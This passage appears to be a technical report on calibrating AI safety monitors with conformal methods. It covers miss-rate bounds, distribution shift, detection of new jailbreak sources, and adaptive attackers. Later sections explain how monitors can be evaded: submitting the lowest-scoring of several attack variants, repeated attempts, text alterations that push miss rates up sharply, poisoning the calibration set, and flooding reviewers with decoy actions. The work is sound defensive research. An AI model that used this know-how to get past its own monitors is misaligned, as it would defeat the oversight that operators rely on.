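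Finally, the operator can keep the review budget and state the weaker bound that it allows. The threshold of 2.64 comes from the volume of traffic, not from the calibration violations, so the exact binomial bound applies directly. If 14 of 100 calibration violations score below the threshold, the operator can claim a miss rate of at most 21% with 95% confidence. If 145 of 1,000 do, the bound falls to 16.5%. A regulator may find both bounds too weak, but they reflect what reviewers can read, whereas a 5% limit would count flagged violations as caught even if they sat unread in the queue.

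### What developers of deployed monitors report

Developers of monitors for language models mostly start from false alarms. The table compares four systems from 2026.

| Source | How the developers set the threshold | What they report about misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues (weapons-related chats) | The main classifier flags 0.1% of public chatbot conversations | Serious successful attacks per thousand red-team queries |
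| Kramár and colleagues (requests for cyberattacks) | Lowest weighted sum of errors, with most weight on false alarms | Miss rate for each type of attack |
| Alfano and colleagues (cyber misuse by agents) | At most 5% of harmless validation runs flagged | 6.9% of harmful passages |
| Anthropic (coding agent's actions) | No numerical threshold; strictness depends on the instructions | 17% of 52 real cases |

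In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. The probe gives a new score at every word or part of a word. At the threshold in the table, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a separate language model reading the text caught 72.7%. They counted false alarms per run and misses per passage, so the two error rates have different units. The harmless runs were deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms.

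Cunningham and colleagues did consider misses when they set the first stage of an earlier version of their system. They chose a threshold that flagged "the vast majority" of past red-team attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. But they gave no target number, and they set the threshold for the second stage, which decides what the system refuses, based on false alarms. Red-teamers then found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 queries. That figure indicates how hard the system is to break, but it doesn't give the miss rate, the share of violations that get through.

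None of the four developers sets a threshold to guarantee a limit on misses, for practical reasons. Ordinary traffic is plentiful and nearly all harmless, so a false alarm rate is easy to measure, whereas violations are rare and expensive to label. Customers also notice false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues write that their previous classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which limited their use. Some operators disclose less, and *SIRF* (2026), which describes a classifier for risky content that has run in production for months, omits the exact thresholds for compliance reasons.

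Setting the threshold by false alarms alone can leave a monitor that catches almost nothing. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested a public classifier for detecting malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to the next. The classifier compares each reply with the documents the agent had read. At the default threshold, it caught 11 of 19 replies that passed on a working instruction and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies. When Xiao chose a threshold that kept false alarms below 2% on calibration replies, the classifier caught only one of the 19 and still flagged 15 of 192 replies to new kinds of legitimate request.

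Published operating points can also be wrong. Xiao recalculated the error rates for all 21 published versions of this classifier and found a mistake in every one. The original code had estimated the rates by interpolating linearly between points on the ROC curve instead of counting the cases on each side of the threshold. For one very simple version, the reported false alarm rate was 50%, but the count gave 23 of 1,500, or 1.5%.

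A developer who prefers to set the false-alarm rate can still bound the miss rate afterwards, as long as the violations used for the bound were not also used to choose the threshold or the monitor. The exact binomial bound then applies, as it does with a fixed review budget. If Anthropic's 52 real cases met that condition, roughly nine misses among them would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the monitor misses at most 28% of such actions.

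## When future violations differ from the calibration set

Every guarantee so far assumes that future violations resemble those in the calibration set. But attackers invent new methods, developers replace the monitored model, and users give agents new kinds of work. Some of these changes leave a guarantee intact, but others can multiply the miss rate without any visible sign.

### Which changes break which guarantee

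At a fixed threshold, the miss rate depends only on how violations score, while selective risk also depends on how common violations are and how harmless traffic scores.

| What changes | Limit on the miss rate | Limit on selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| How often violations occur | holds | can fail |
| The harmless traffic | holds | can fail |
| The kinds of violation, or their mix | can fail | can fail |
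| The monitored model | can fail | can fail |
| The monitor | can fail | can fail |

If a monitor misses 5% of violations and flags 2% of harmless cases, its selective risk is 0.6% when 10% of all cases are violations, which meets a 1% limit. If violations make up 20% of cases instead, selective risk rises to 1.3% and exceeds the limit, even though the monitor still misses 5% of violations.

When only the frequency of violations changes, statisticians call it "label shift". In "covariate shift", the mix of cases changes, but any particular case is as likely to be a violation as before. Covariate shift can still break a limit on the miss rate. For example, if a coding agent starts handling email, more of its violations will involve email, and the monitor may be worse at spotting those. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution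 shifts*, warn that real changes are often more complex than either type. In an epidemic, for example, more people have the disease, and mutations can also change its symptoms. Similarly, when someone publishes a new jailbreak, attacks become more frequent and look different.

A change to the monitor is the easiest to deal with. The operator can rescore the stored calibration violations with the new version and reset the threshold, as long as nobody trained the new version on them. Replacing the monitored model is harder, because the new model may commit different violations. For a probe, the meaning of the activations changes too. Running the new model over old transcripts would give the probe new activations, but the violations would still be the old model's, so the operator needs violations from the new model.

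### One new kind of violation

Suppose a share ε of future violations are of a kind that was missing from the calibration set. The overall miss rate is then

$$M = (1-\varepsilon)\,M_{\text{old}} + \varepsilon\,M_{\text{new}}.$$

If 10% of future violations are of a kind absent from the calibration set and the monitor misses all of them, the overall miss rate rises from 5% to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%.

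The limit can fail even if the monitor catches some of the new violations. Google's probe for cyberattack requests missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks and 42.5% of those rewritten as stories. If 10% of attacks were rewritten as stories and the rest used known jailbreaks, the probe would miss 6.4% overall.

The operator's own figures may even improve. In the running example, with 1,000 violations a month, the monitor would catch 855 of the 900 familiar violations and none of the 100 new ones. After reviewers confirmed those 855, an operator who still trusted the 5% limit would calculate that there were at most 855 / 0.95 = 900 violations and that the monitor had missed at most 45, when it had actually missed 145.

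An operator can leave a margin for new kinds of violations, but only a small one. If the monitor might miss 3% of future violations regardless of the threshold, the miss rate on familiar ones has to be 2.1% to keep the total miss rate at 5%. Even with the score distribution known exactly, this would raise false alarms from about 20,000 a month to 49,000. If more than 5% of violations always get very low scores, the operator can meet the target only with a threshold so low that the monitor clears too little to be useful.

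### Limiting the damage by the size of the change

Total variation distance measures how far two distributions differ. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

A violation scoring below the threshold is one such event, so the miss rate at a given threshold can't rise by more than the distance between the old and new distributions of violations. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the corresponding result for conformal prediction's average guarantee. In the mixture above, the distance is at most 10%, which limits the miss rate to 15%, compared with the exact figure of 14.5%.

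Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a more general bound that also covers gradual drift and violations that depend on each other. The operator gives each calibration violation a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and chooses the highest threshold t for which

$$\frac{1+\sum_{i:\,S_i<t} w_i}{1+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i} \le \alpha.$$

With equal weights of 1, this is ordinary conformal risk control. The probability of missing the next violation is then at most

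$$\alpha + \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,d_i}{1+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole sequence of violations in its original order and its distribution after swapping calibration violation $i$ with the future violation. If the violations are exchangeable, every $d_i$ is zero and the usual guarantee holds. If they are independent, $d_i$ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two swapped violations. In the mixture example, this general bound allows a rise of nearly 19 percentage points, while the simpler bound allows 10 and is therefore tighter.

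Giving recent violations more weight helps when the distribution drifts. Suppose each new violation's distribution differs from the previous one by 0.01 percentage points in total variation, and these differences add up. With 1,000 equally weighted calibration violations, the drift adds about 10 percentage points to the bound. If each violation instead gets 99% of the weight of the one after it, the drift adds only about 2 percentage points, but the weighted sample is only as precise as about 199 equally weighted violations. If the weights fall too fast, the rule becomes useless. For a 5% target, the calibration weights must add up to at least 19, on a scale where the future violation has weight 1. They can't reach that total if each violation has less than 95% of the weight of the next, however many violations the operator has collected.

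Barber and colleagues tried such weights on electricity data from Australia. Ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to 90%. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method from yes-or-no errors to graded losses.

Barber and colleagues point out that the distances can be calculated from scores instead of whole cases. Replacing one kind of violation with a completely different kind doesn't weaken the guarantee if both get the same scores. The bound can still be loose. If the average violation score in the running example fell from 3.7 to 3.5, the distance would be 8%, so the bound would allow a miss rate of 13%, while the actual rate would be 7.4%.

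An operator also can't calculate the bound without knowing how the new violations score. The bound is mainly useful for showing how much change a guarantee could tolerate. For instance, a monitor certified at 2% would still meet a 5% limit after any change of up to 3 percentage points in total variation.

### Reweighting for a known change

An operator who knows how the violations have changed can correct the threshold. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration case by the density ratio

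$$w(x) = \frac{\text{density of } x \text{ in future cases}}{\text{density of } x \text{ in calibration cases}}.$$

Cases that will become more common count for more. For a new case x, the monitor uses the highest threshold t that satisfies

$$\frac{w(x)+\sum_{i:\,S_i<t} w(x_i)}{w(x)+\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)} \le \alpha.$$

The threshold now depends on the new case's weight, so it differs from case to case. If the weights are correct, the average guarantee holds again.

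A monitor calibrated on violations needs the density ratio among violations. Under covariate shift, the operator can estimate the weights from unlabelled traffic, without labelling new violations. Each case is as likely to be a violation as before, so the ratio among violations equals the ratio in all traffic multiplied by a constant, which cancels in the formula.

Suppose 80 of an agent's 100 calibration violations happened during coding and 20 during email work, and email work then becomes four times as common relative to coding. Each coding violation gets a weight of 1 and each email violation a weight of 4. When the agent takes a new email action, the calibration violations below the threshold can have a total weight of at most 4.2, which allows four coding violations or one email violation. For a new coding action, the limit is 7.05. Without weights, up to four violations of either kind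 could fall below the threshold.

Uneven weights make the result less certain. A common formula for the effective sample size is

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2},$$

which gives 64 for these 100 violations. Tibshirani and colleagues saw the same cost when they predicted the noise made by aircraft wings. After they changed the mix of test cases, ordinary prediction intervals with a 90% target contained the right answer 82.2% of the time. Correct weights raised this to 90.8%, but the results varied more between random splits of the data.

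The method can't estimate how a new kind of violation will score if the calibration set contains no examples of it, and its theorem excludes such cases. A monitor that could recognise every unfamiliar case might flag them all, but estimated weights are least reliable for those cases. As *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes, the theorem also assumes that the new distribution doesn't depend on the calibration data. Its guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attacker who studies the threshold and adapts to it.

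Estimating the weights can fail even when the method is appropriate. The usual approach is to train a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones and turn its predictions into density ratios. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this on four classifiers of harmful text, training the second classifier on their internal representations (768 to 4,096 numbers per text) and keeping every weight between 0.1 and 10.

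For three of the four safety classifiers, the second classifier separated old from new texts perfectly. All 300 calibration examples therefore got the minimum weight of 0.1, which is almost the same as not weighting them at all. An operator could easily overlook this failure because the effective sample size was the full 300, normally a good sign. Overfitting was at least part of the cause. When Leong randomly split unchanged data for one safety classifier, the second classifier was 94% accurate on its training data but hardly better than chance on held-out data.

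Compressing the representations to 32 numbers raised the share of cases whose prediction set contained the right label. On public jailbreak prompts, with a 90% target, that share rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, it fell sharply again for both models. The gains with 32 numbers don't show that reweighting restores the guarantee, because all the calibration texts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, which violates the covariate shift assumption.

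### Adjusting the threshold after each error

A different approach makes no assumption about how the data change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the working target after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

For a monitor, t counts violations, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the monitor missed violation t and 0 if it caught it. The step size γ controls how fast the working target moves. With α = 5% and γ = 0.005, the value used in the paper's experiments, each miss lowers the working target by 0.475 percentage points and each catch raises it by 0.025, so it takes 19 catches to offset one miss.

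Suppose the working target starts at α, which is below 50%. If the monitor misses m of the first T violations, then

$$\left|\frac{m}{T}-\alpha\right| \le \frac{1-\alpha+\gamma}{\gamma\,T},$$

whatever those violations look like. The proof uses the fact that the working target can't run away. If it falls below zero, the monitor flags everything, so the next violation can't be a miss and the target rises again. If it exceeds 1, the monitor clears everything, and the next violation pushes it back down. Adding up all the updates then gives the bound.

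Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility with a 90% target. A fixed target failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed within the variation expected by chance.

The guarantee takes a long time to become useful for rare violations. With these settings, the bound after T violations is 191/T, so the observed miss rate is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of 5% only after 19,100 violations, or 19 months in the running example. Raising γ to 0.05 cuts this to 2,000 violations, but then a single miss lowers the working target from 5% to 0.25%. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the standard one because it covers only the average over the stream. A monitor could miss every violation for a month and still meet the guarantee over several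 years.

The bigger obstacle is that the operator seldom knows $\text{err}_t$. Stock market predictions can be checked the next day, but when a monitor clears a violation, usually nobody labels it, so the update never receives $\text{err}_t = 1$. In the running example, only about one cleared action in 20,000 is a violation.

Updating only on violations that reviewers confirm would be worse than not updating. Every confirmed violation is one the monitor caught, so the operator's records would contain no misses and every update would raise the working target. If the violations don't change and the true miss rate always matches that target, the monitor in the running example would miss about 26% of violations after one month and about 95% after a year.

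### A limit for each kind of violation

An operator who can name the kinds of violation in advance can protect the guarantee against changes in their mix. If kind g makes up a share $\pi_g$ of violations and has a miss rate of $M_g$, then

$$M = \sum_g \pi_g M_g .$$

If the miss rate $M_g$ is at most 5% for every kind of violation $g$, the overall miss rate is at most 5% for any mix of kinds, even in a month when all violations are of the kind that is hardest to detect.

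For a high-confidence guarantee, the operator applies the umbrella algorithm to each kind of violation separately and uses the lowest resulting threshold, because the kind of a future violation isn't known in advance. No correction for testing several kinds is necessary. The kind whose violations most often get low scores needs the lowest threshold, so a threshold low enough for that kind is low enough for all of them. The final threshold can't be higher than the one calculated for that kind, which is too high with probability at most δ.

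Each kind of violation still needs its own sample. At α = δ = 5%, ten kinds require 590 violations in total, or 190 if the guarantee only has to hold on average.

False alarms may be the larger drawback. The table gives median figures for both approaches in the running example, assuming ten kinds of violation that all score alike and α = δ = 5%.

| Labelled violations | One pooled limit: false alarms a month | Ten separate limits: false alarms a month |
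|---|---|---|
| 590 (59 of each kind) | 29,000 | 255,000 |
| 10,000 (1,000 of each kind) | 21,000 | 34,000 |

With 59 violations of each of ten kinds, the threshold is the lowest of all 590 scores, so one unusual example can set it for every kind. An operator with few labeled violations might therefore define two or three broad kinds instead of ten narrow ones, and accept that the mix within each kind could still change.

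Setting separate limits for each kind of violation doesn't cover kinds that nobody has thought of. Zhang and colleagues tested Conf-Guard, their system for stopping conversations before a jailbreak succeeds, on unfamiliar attacks. They calibrated it on ten of their 13 attack strategies and tested it on the other three (ActorAttack, Crescendo and Foot in the Door). The guarantee held for most of the underlying classifiers but sometimes failed, for example with LlamaPromptGuard-2. This was a fairly mild test, since the same language model wrote the attacks for calibration and testing. Attacks written by humans using an unfamiliar method could differ much more from the calibration set.

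### Noticing that the traffic has changed

An operator who can't prevent a guarantee from lapsing can still try to detect when it might have. The simplest signal is a change in the distribution of scores, which can be measured without labels. Leong compared the most recent scores with a reference sample using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. He raised an alarm when the gap was larger than in nearly all of 50 streams without a change.

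Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a changed source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks from public databases. Four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes and 20 random seeds gave 800 tests. In 694 of them (86.8%), the alarm came after the change and a parallel stream without a change raised no alarm. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. All the failures were false alarms, either before the change or in the parallel stream, and none were missed changes.

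These results are less reassuring for a limit on the miss rate. Because the stream went from all harmless to mostly harmful, much of what the method detected was a rise in the frequency of violations, which does not by itself change the miss rate. The changed prompts also made up the whole stream after the switch. When Leong mixed them into harmless traffic, they had to make up at least 20% of the traffic for the method to detect 80% of changes. In the running example, violations make up 0.1% of traffic, so a new kind that accounts for a tenth of them would be one action in 10,000.

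More varied harmless prompts can also cause false alarms. When Leong drew harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the same mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. An operator should therefore calibrate such a detector on real traffic, but a new product feature could still trigger false alarms even if the violations don't change.

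Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, look for new attack methods specifically. They call an attack method applied to a given model a "source". Their detector, Persist-3, works as follows:

1. For each known source, measure how far a new prompt's internal representation lies from that source's typical prompts.
2. Turn the distance into a p-value, which is roughly the share of that source's calibration prompts that lie at least as far out.
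3. Average −log(p) over the last ten prompts, so that a high value means the source explains them badly.
4. Take the lowest average among the known sources, which belongs to the source that explains the prompts best.
5. Raise an alarm if this value stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

A switch from one known method to another shouldn't trigger an alarm, because the new prompts still fit a known source. The detector bases its decision on only the last 12 prompts, so those from the earlier method soon stop affecting it.

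The theory assumes that the developers fix the detector before the stream begins and that each source's calibration prompts are independent draws from it. It also assumes that the attacker draws prompts independently from one source until switching to another. Under these assumptions, how quickly the detector can recognise a new source depends on the known source closest to it. Let Δ be the amount by which the average evidence against that closest source exceeds the threshold. With K known sources, $n_c$ calibration prompts for each and three consecutive crossings, a window of

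$$W \ge \frac{[\ln(n_c+1)]^2}{2\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{3K}{\eta}$$

prompts is enough to detect the new source with probability at least 1 − η. For ten sources, 99 calibration prompts each and η = 5%, that is 68 prompts if Δ = 1 and 272 if Δ = 0.5.

Qian and colleagues tested eleven attack methods on four language models, treating each method in turn as unknown. In streams of 1,000 prompts that switched to the unknown method halfway through, Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the switches, while SR-DKW, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. Attack methods close to a known one were the hardest to detect, as the theory predicts.

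The researchers also replayed recorded attacks to see what the alarms would add to two existing jailbreak detectors. After an alarm, the system sent every further prompt in the stream to stricter review. This policy intercepted an additional 7.0 to 10.0% of the attacks that had originally succeeded, assuming the review stopped every attack sent to it. It also escalated another 8.0 to 16.1% of the prompts in those streams.

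Persist-3 tests only whether attacks look new and puts no limit on missed violations. It also needs its input to consist of attacks. Harmless prompts would probably look unlike every known attack too, so an operator couldn't simply run it on ordinary traffic. Running it only on confirmed violations would avoid that problem but leave out the ones the monitor missed.

### Testing whether the guarantee has lapsed

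A change in traffic matters only if it raises the error rate too far. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test the error rate itself. They calculate an upper confidence bound U on the original rate and, as new labels arrive, a lower confidence bound $L_t$ on the current rate. Their test raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase the operator will tolerate. An operator with a fixed limit can compare $L_t$ with that limit instead.

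An ordinary confidence bound, rechecked after every new label, would cause too many false alarms because each check is another chance for the bound to be wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. If the error rate never rises beyond the tolerance, the test's probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, even if the operator checks after every label. This guarantee allows for labels that arrive late and a distribution that keeps changing during the test.

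A betting game can test whether the miss rate has risen above a 5% limit. The operator starts with \$1 of imaginary money. For each randomly sampled violation, the operator multiplies the money by 0.9 if the monitor caught it and by 2.9 if the monitor missed it. At a miss rate of exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 2.9 = 1, so the operator makes no profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching \$20 is then at most 1 in 20. If the miss rate has risen to 14.5%, as in the mixture example, the money grows and reaches \$20 after roughly 50 violations.

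Smaller increases take much longer to detect. If the miss rate has risen to only 7%, detecting the increase takes roughly 800 violations, even with bets chosen for that rate. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that the expected delay grows as the increase in the error rate shrinks.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines a betting test with reweighting. The system first tries to adapt to a change in the inputs, and raises an alarm only if its predictions no longer fit the labels after that adjustment. A second test uses only the inputs, which helps identify the cause. For example, if a model predicts sepsis and the patients become somewhat younger, the system can adapt without an alarm. If they become much older than any in the training data, both tests react. If a new strain of bacteria makes the disease worse in children,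 only the test that uses labels reacts, because the patients look the same as before. Prinster and colleagues have since added an assumption missing from earlier versions of their theory, and they report that this doesn't affect their experiments.

For a monitor, the test on inputs can run without labels, but it doesn't show whether the miss rate has risen. The other test requires labels showing which cases were violations. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tries to avoid that requirement by tracking likely errors instead of confirmed ones. This is difficult for a monitor, because the method would have to recognise violations that the monitor itself scored as harmless.

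The betting game fails the same way as the adaptive threshold if the operator labels only flagged cases. Every confirmed violation then multiplies the money by 0.9, so the test can never raise an alarm, even if the monitor misses nearly every violation. For the test to work, the operator also has to find and label violations among the cleared cases.

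## When someone adapts to the monitor

An attacker who can find out what a monitor catches will choose violations that it misses. Unlike ordinary changes in traffic, this change depends on the monitor's scores. More calibration data on ordinary violations doesn't help, because it only shows more precisely how those violations score, while the attacker submits the ones that score unusually low.

Suppose an attacker in the running example has a copy of the monitor, writes ten versions of each attack and submits only the one with the lowest score. If the ten scores are independent, the lowest falls below the threshold of 2.055 with probability

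$$1-0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

The monitor now misses 40% of this attacker's violations, and would even if the operator had set the threshold using a million labelled examples. To get back to 5%, the operator would need a threshold that misses only 0.5% of ordinary violations, which would raise false alarms from about 20,000 a month to 129,000.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker without a copy of the monitor can submit all ten versions. The miss rate stays at 5% and the guarantee still holds, but the attacker again has a 40% chance of getting at least one violation through. With 100 independent attempts, the chance is 99.4%.

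Real attempts usually resemble each other, so the chance that at least one succeeds grows more slowly than it would if they were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported how often hidden instructions got past the safeguards of an earlier Anthropic model. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The attacks probably failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded fairly easily in others. These figures describe a model's own resistance, but a monitor's misses may cluster in the same way.

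The operator can limit the number of attempts. If the operator closes an account after its third confirmed violation, an attacker with one account has a 14% chance of success, assuming independent attempts. Claude Code's rule of stopping after three blocks in a row has a similar effect on an agent that keeps trying. An attacker who can open new accounts gets around such a limit. Also, if an attacker learns from each block, later attempts will no longer resemble the calibration violations.

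### Ray's robustness margin

Ray proves a bound for an attacker who alters what the monitor reads. The attacker knows the scoring method and the threshold, and can change the text up to a budget ρ, such as a maximum number of inserted tokens (words or parts of words). The changes can depend on the monitor's earlier decisions. The agent's action and its effect stay the same, so changing the text doesn't change whether the action is a violation.

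Let $M(t)$ be the ordinary miss rate at threshold $t$, and $M_\rho(t)$ the highest miss rate the attacker can cause within the budget. The robustness margin is the largest possible increase at any threshold:

$$\eta(\rho) = \sup_t\,\big[M_\rho(t)-M(t)\big].$$

Suppose the operator wants at most a share α of runs to contain a missed violation, and splits this limit over H steps. Calibration on unaltered violations keeps the average miss rate per step at or below α/H. The attack can add at most η(ρ) to that, and adding up the steps gives

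$$P(\text{run contains a missed violation}) \le \min\{1,\; \alpha + H\,\eta(\rho)\}.$$

With α = 5%, 20 steps and a margin of one percentage point, the bound is 25%. With a margin of five points, it exceeds 100% and is useless. An operator who calibrates on whole runs could define the margin per run instead of per step, which removes the factor H. But the attacker can still alter every step, so the per-run margin would probably be larger.

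A corollary restores the original guarantee if the operator knows that η(ρ) is below α/H. The operator can then calibrate each step to the stricter target α/H − η(ρ). For single actions with a 5% limit and a margin of three points, the target becomes 2%. Calibrating to 2% requires at least 49 calibration violations instead of 19. It also raises false alarms in the running example to about 50,000 a month, even with known score distributions. For a run of 20 steps, the corollary applies only if the margin is below 0.25 points.

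The corollary needs an upper limit on the margin, but an experiment can only show that the margin is at least as large as the measured increase in the miss rate. Ray measured the effect of one alteration, chosen in advance, on 11 language models acting as monitors. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of them. The results for the other three were consistent with no change, but a different alteration might have raised their miss rates. In a smaller test, Ray calibrated one model's threshold to a 10% target, and the strongest alteration tried raised its miss rate from 3.7% to 88.9%.

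A long record of failed attacks doesn't establish the upper limit either. Willison (2026), a software developer, made this point about 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection. If those attempts were a random sample of all future attempts, they would support an upper limit of 0.05% on the success rate, with 95% confidence, but a more capable attacker may not resemble anyone in the sample.

An operator can sometimes block one way of manipulating a monitor by limiting what it reads. Claude Code's monitor never reads web pages, so text hidden in one can't directly change its verdict, although the text can still influence what the agent does. Ray describes CaMeL, a system that separates an agent's instructions from outside data, as an attempt to reduce the margin.

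### Lowering the threshold to allow for an attack

A proven limit on how far an attack can move the score would solve this problem. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) derived one for image classifiers in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*. They assumed that the attacker can make only small changes to the pixels, with the square root of the sum of the squared changes at most r. Under such attacks, the label sets from ordinary conformal prediction contained the right label only about 30% of the time, when they should have contained it 90% of the time.

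Their correction also works for a monitor. Suppose no permitted change can lower a violation's score by more than $M$. The operator calculates the threshold $t$ from unaltered violations and flags every case that scores at least $t-M$. A violation that originally scored $t$ or more still scores at least $t-M$ after the attack, so the average guarantee holds.

To find M, Gendler and colleagues add random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and average their scores. The average changes only slowly as the image changes. If the original scores lie between 0 and 1, applying the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ to the average gives a score that can move by at most

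$$M = \frac{r}{\sigma}.$$

In practice the average comes from a finite number of noisy copies, and they left a rigorous allowance for that error to future work.

They also show that if the threshold stays where it was, the worst miss rate is the share of unaltered violations that score below $t+M$. The table applies both results to the running example, where the score distributions are known.

| Largest drop in score (M) | Worst miss rate with the threshold at 2.055 | False alarms a month with the threshold lowered by M |
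|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 60,000 |
| 1 | 26% | 146,000 |

Lowering the threshold by M can meet a target that Ray's corollary cannot. If scores can drop by 1, the corollary's margin is 38 percentage points, because the margin is defined over every threshold, including those in the middle of the violation scores. With a margin that large, the corollary could never reach a 5% target. An operator who knows M should therefore lower the threshold by M instead.

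Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the computation needed. In one version of their method, the operator adds noise once to each calibration case and once to each new case, and calibrates to a stricter target:

$$\alpha' = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

For α = 5%, this gives 1.6% when r/σ is 0.5 and 0.4% when it is 1. The minimum number of calibration violations therefore rises from 19 to 62 in the first case and 244 in the second. The idea has been used to approve image classifications that a small change was unlikely to have altered. In one test, the method approved 56% of the photographs using one model run per decision, compared with 70% for a standard method that needed 1,950 runs. About 2% of cases were false approvals, within the 5% limit.

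Both methods assume that the original case arises independently of the attacker, who only modifies it. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the attacker must not control the distribution of unaltered inputs. People who attack a monitor usually control that distribution, because they decide which violation to attempt.

### Why such limits are hard to state for text and actions

A small change to an image's pixels rarely changes what the image shows, so a limit on pixel changes covers many attacks that leave the picture looking the same to people. Text has no comparable measure of distance. Adding the single word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, but a paraphrase can preserve the meaning even if it replaces nearly every word. Google's researchers had a model rewrite requests for cyberattacks as stories, which kept the requests' purpose but would have exceeded any modest limit on changed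 words.

Even modest limits are hard to prove. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a classifier that sorts news articles by topic. The standard method could guarantee that the verdict would stay the same for 89% of articles if an attacker changed one token, but only 15% if the attacker changed five.

In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a safety filter for combined text and images, using memes in which neither the words nor the picture seemed unsafe alone. Among 100 examples where at least one method could guarantee anything, their guarantee against joint attacks on text and image held for an average of about three tokens added at the end of the text. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, it held for an average of only a third of a token, compared with about one for a guarantee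 covering text alone. They attribute this to the examples, because changing one or two words is often enough to switch the filter's verdict. The full calculation took about 500 seconds per example on a high-end chip.

An agent can delete the same files with a single command, a script or a request to another program. These actions have little text in common, and Ray's bound doesn't cover switching between them because it holds the action fixed. An operator would need a distance measure that places all ways of causing the same harm close together, and a proof that the monitor's score barely changes between them. A monitor with that property would already be very good at recognising harm.

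### Attacks on the calibration set and the reviewers

An attacker may also be able to influence the calibration data. Suppose an operator has 100 genuine violations and adds 900 from live traffic, all submitted by one attacker who made them easy to detect. With 1,000 violations, the high-confidence rule allows 38 to fall below the threshold. All 38 could be genuine ones, in which case the monitor would miss about 38% of genuine violations. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) offers guarantees against limited tampering with calibration features and labels. Taking at most one violation from each account is a simpler precaution, and it also helps keep the cases independent.

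A different attack uses up the reviewers' time without changing the miss rate. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes the equivalent for conformal prediction, where an attacker keeps the right label in the set but makes the set too large to be useful. With a monitor, the attacker can submit harmless actions that look highly suspicious. If these took up 4,000 of the running example's 5,000 monthly reviews, the share of violations that nobody examines would rise from 14% to about 37%.

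### Calibrating on red-team attacks

An operator can calibrate the threshold on attempts by people who are trying to beat the monitor, instead of limiting what an attacker can change. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer hire randomly chosen red teams for this. Their guarantee covers conversations by attackers drawn at random from one pool, so if future attackers come from the same pool, calibration already accounts for how each one adapts during a conversation.

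This is the best available argument for an average guarantee against adaptive people. It needs no measure of distance between texts, and it covers paraphrases, stories and slow build-ups in whatever proportion the pool uses them. Unlike robust conformal prediction, it also allows attackers to choose their own violations.

The argument weakens once attackers learn the threshold. The calibration attackers couldn't react to it because the operator set it after they had finished. Future attackers will see which conversations the monitor ends and try again with that knowledge. Their first conversations may still be exchangeable with the calibration set, but later ones aren't. If one attacker publishes a method that works, other attackers can start from it.

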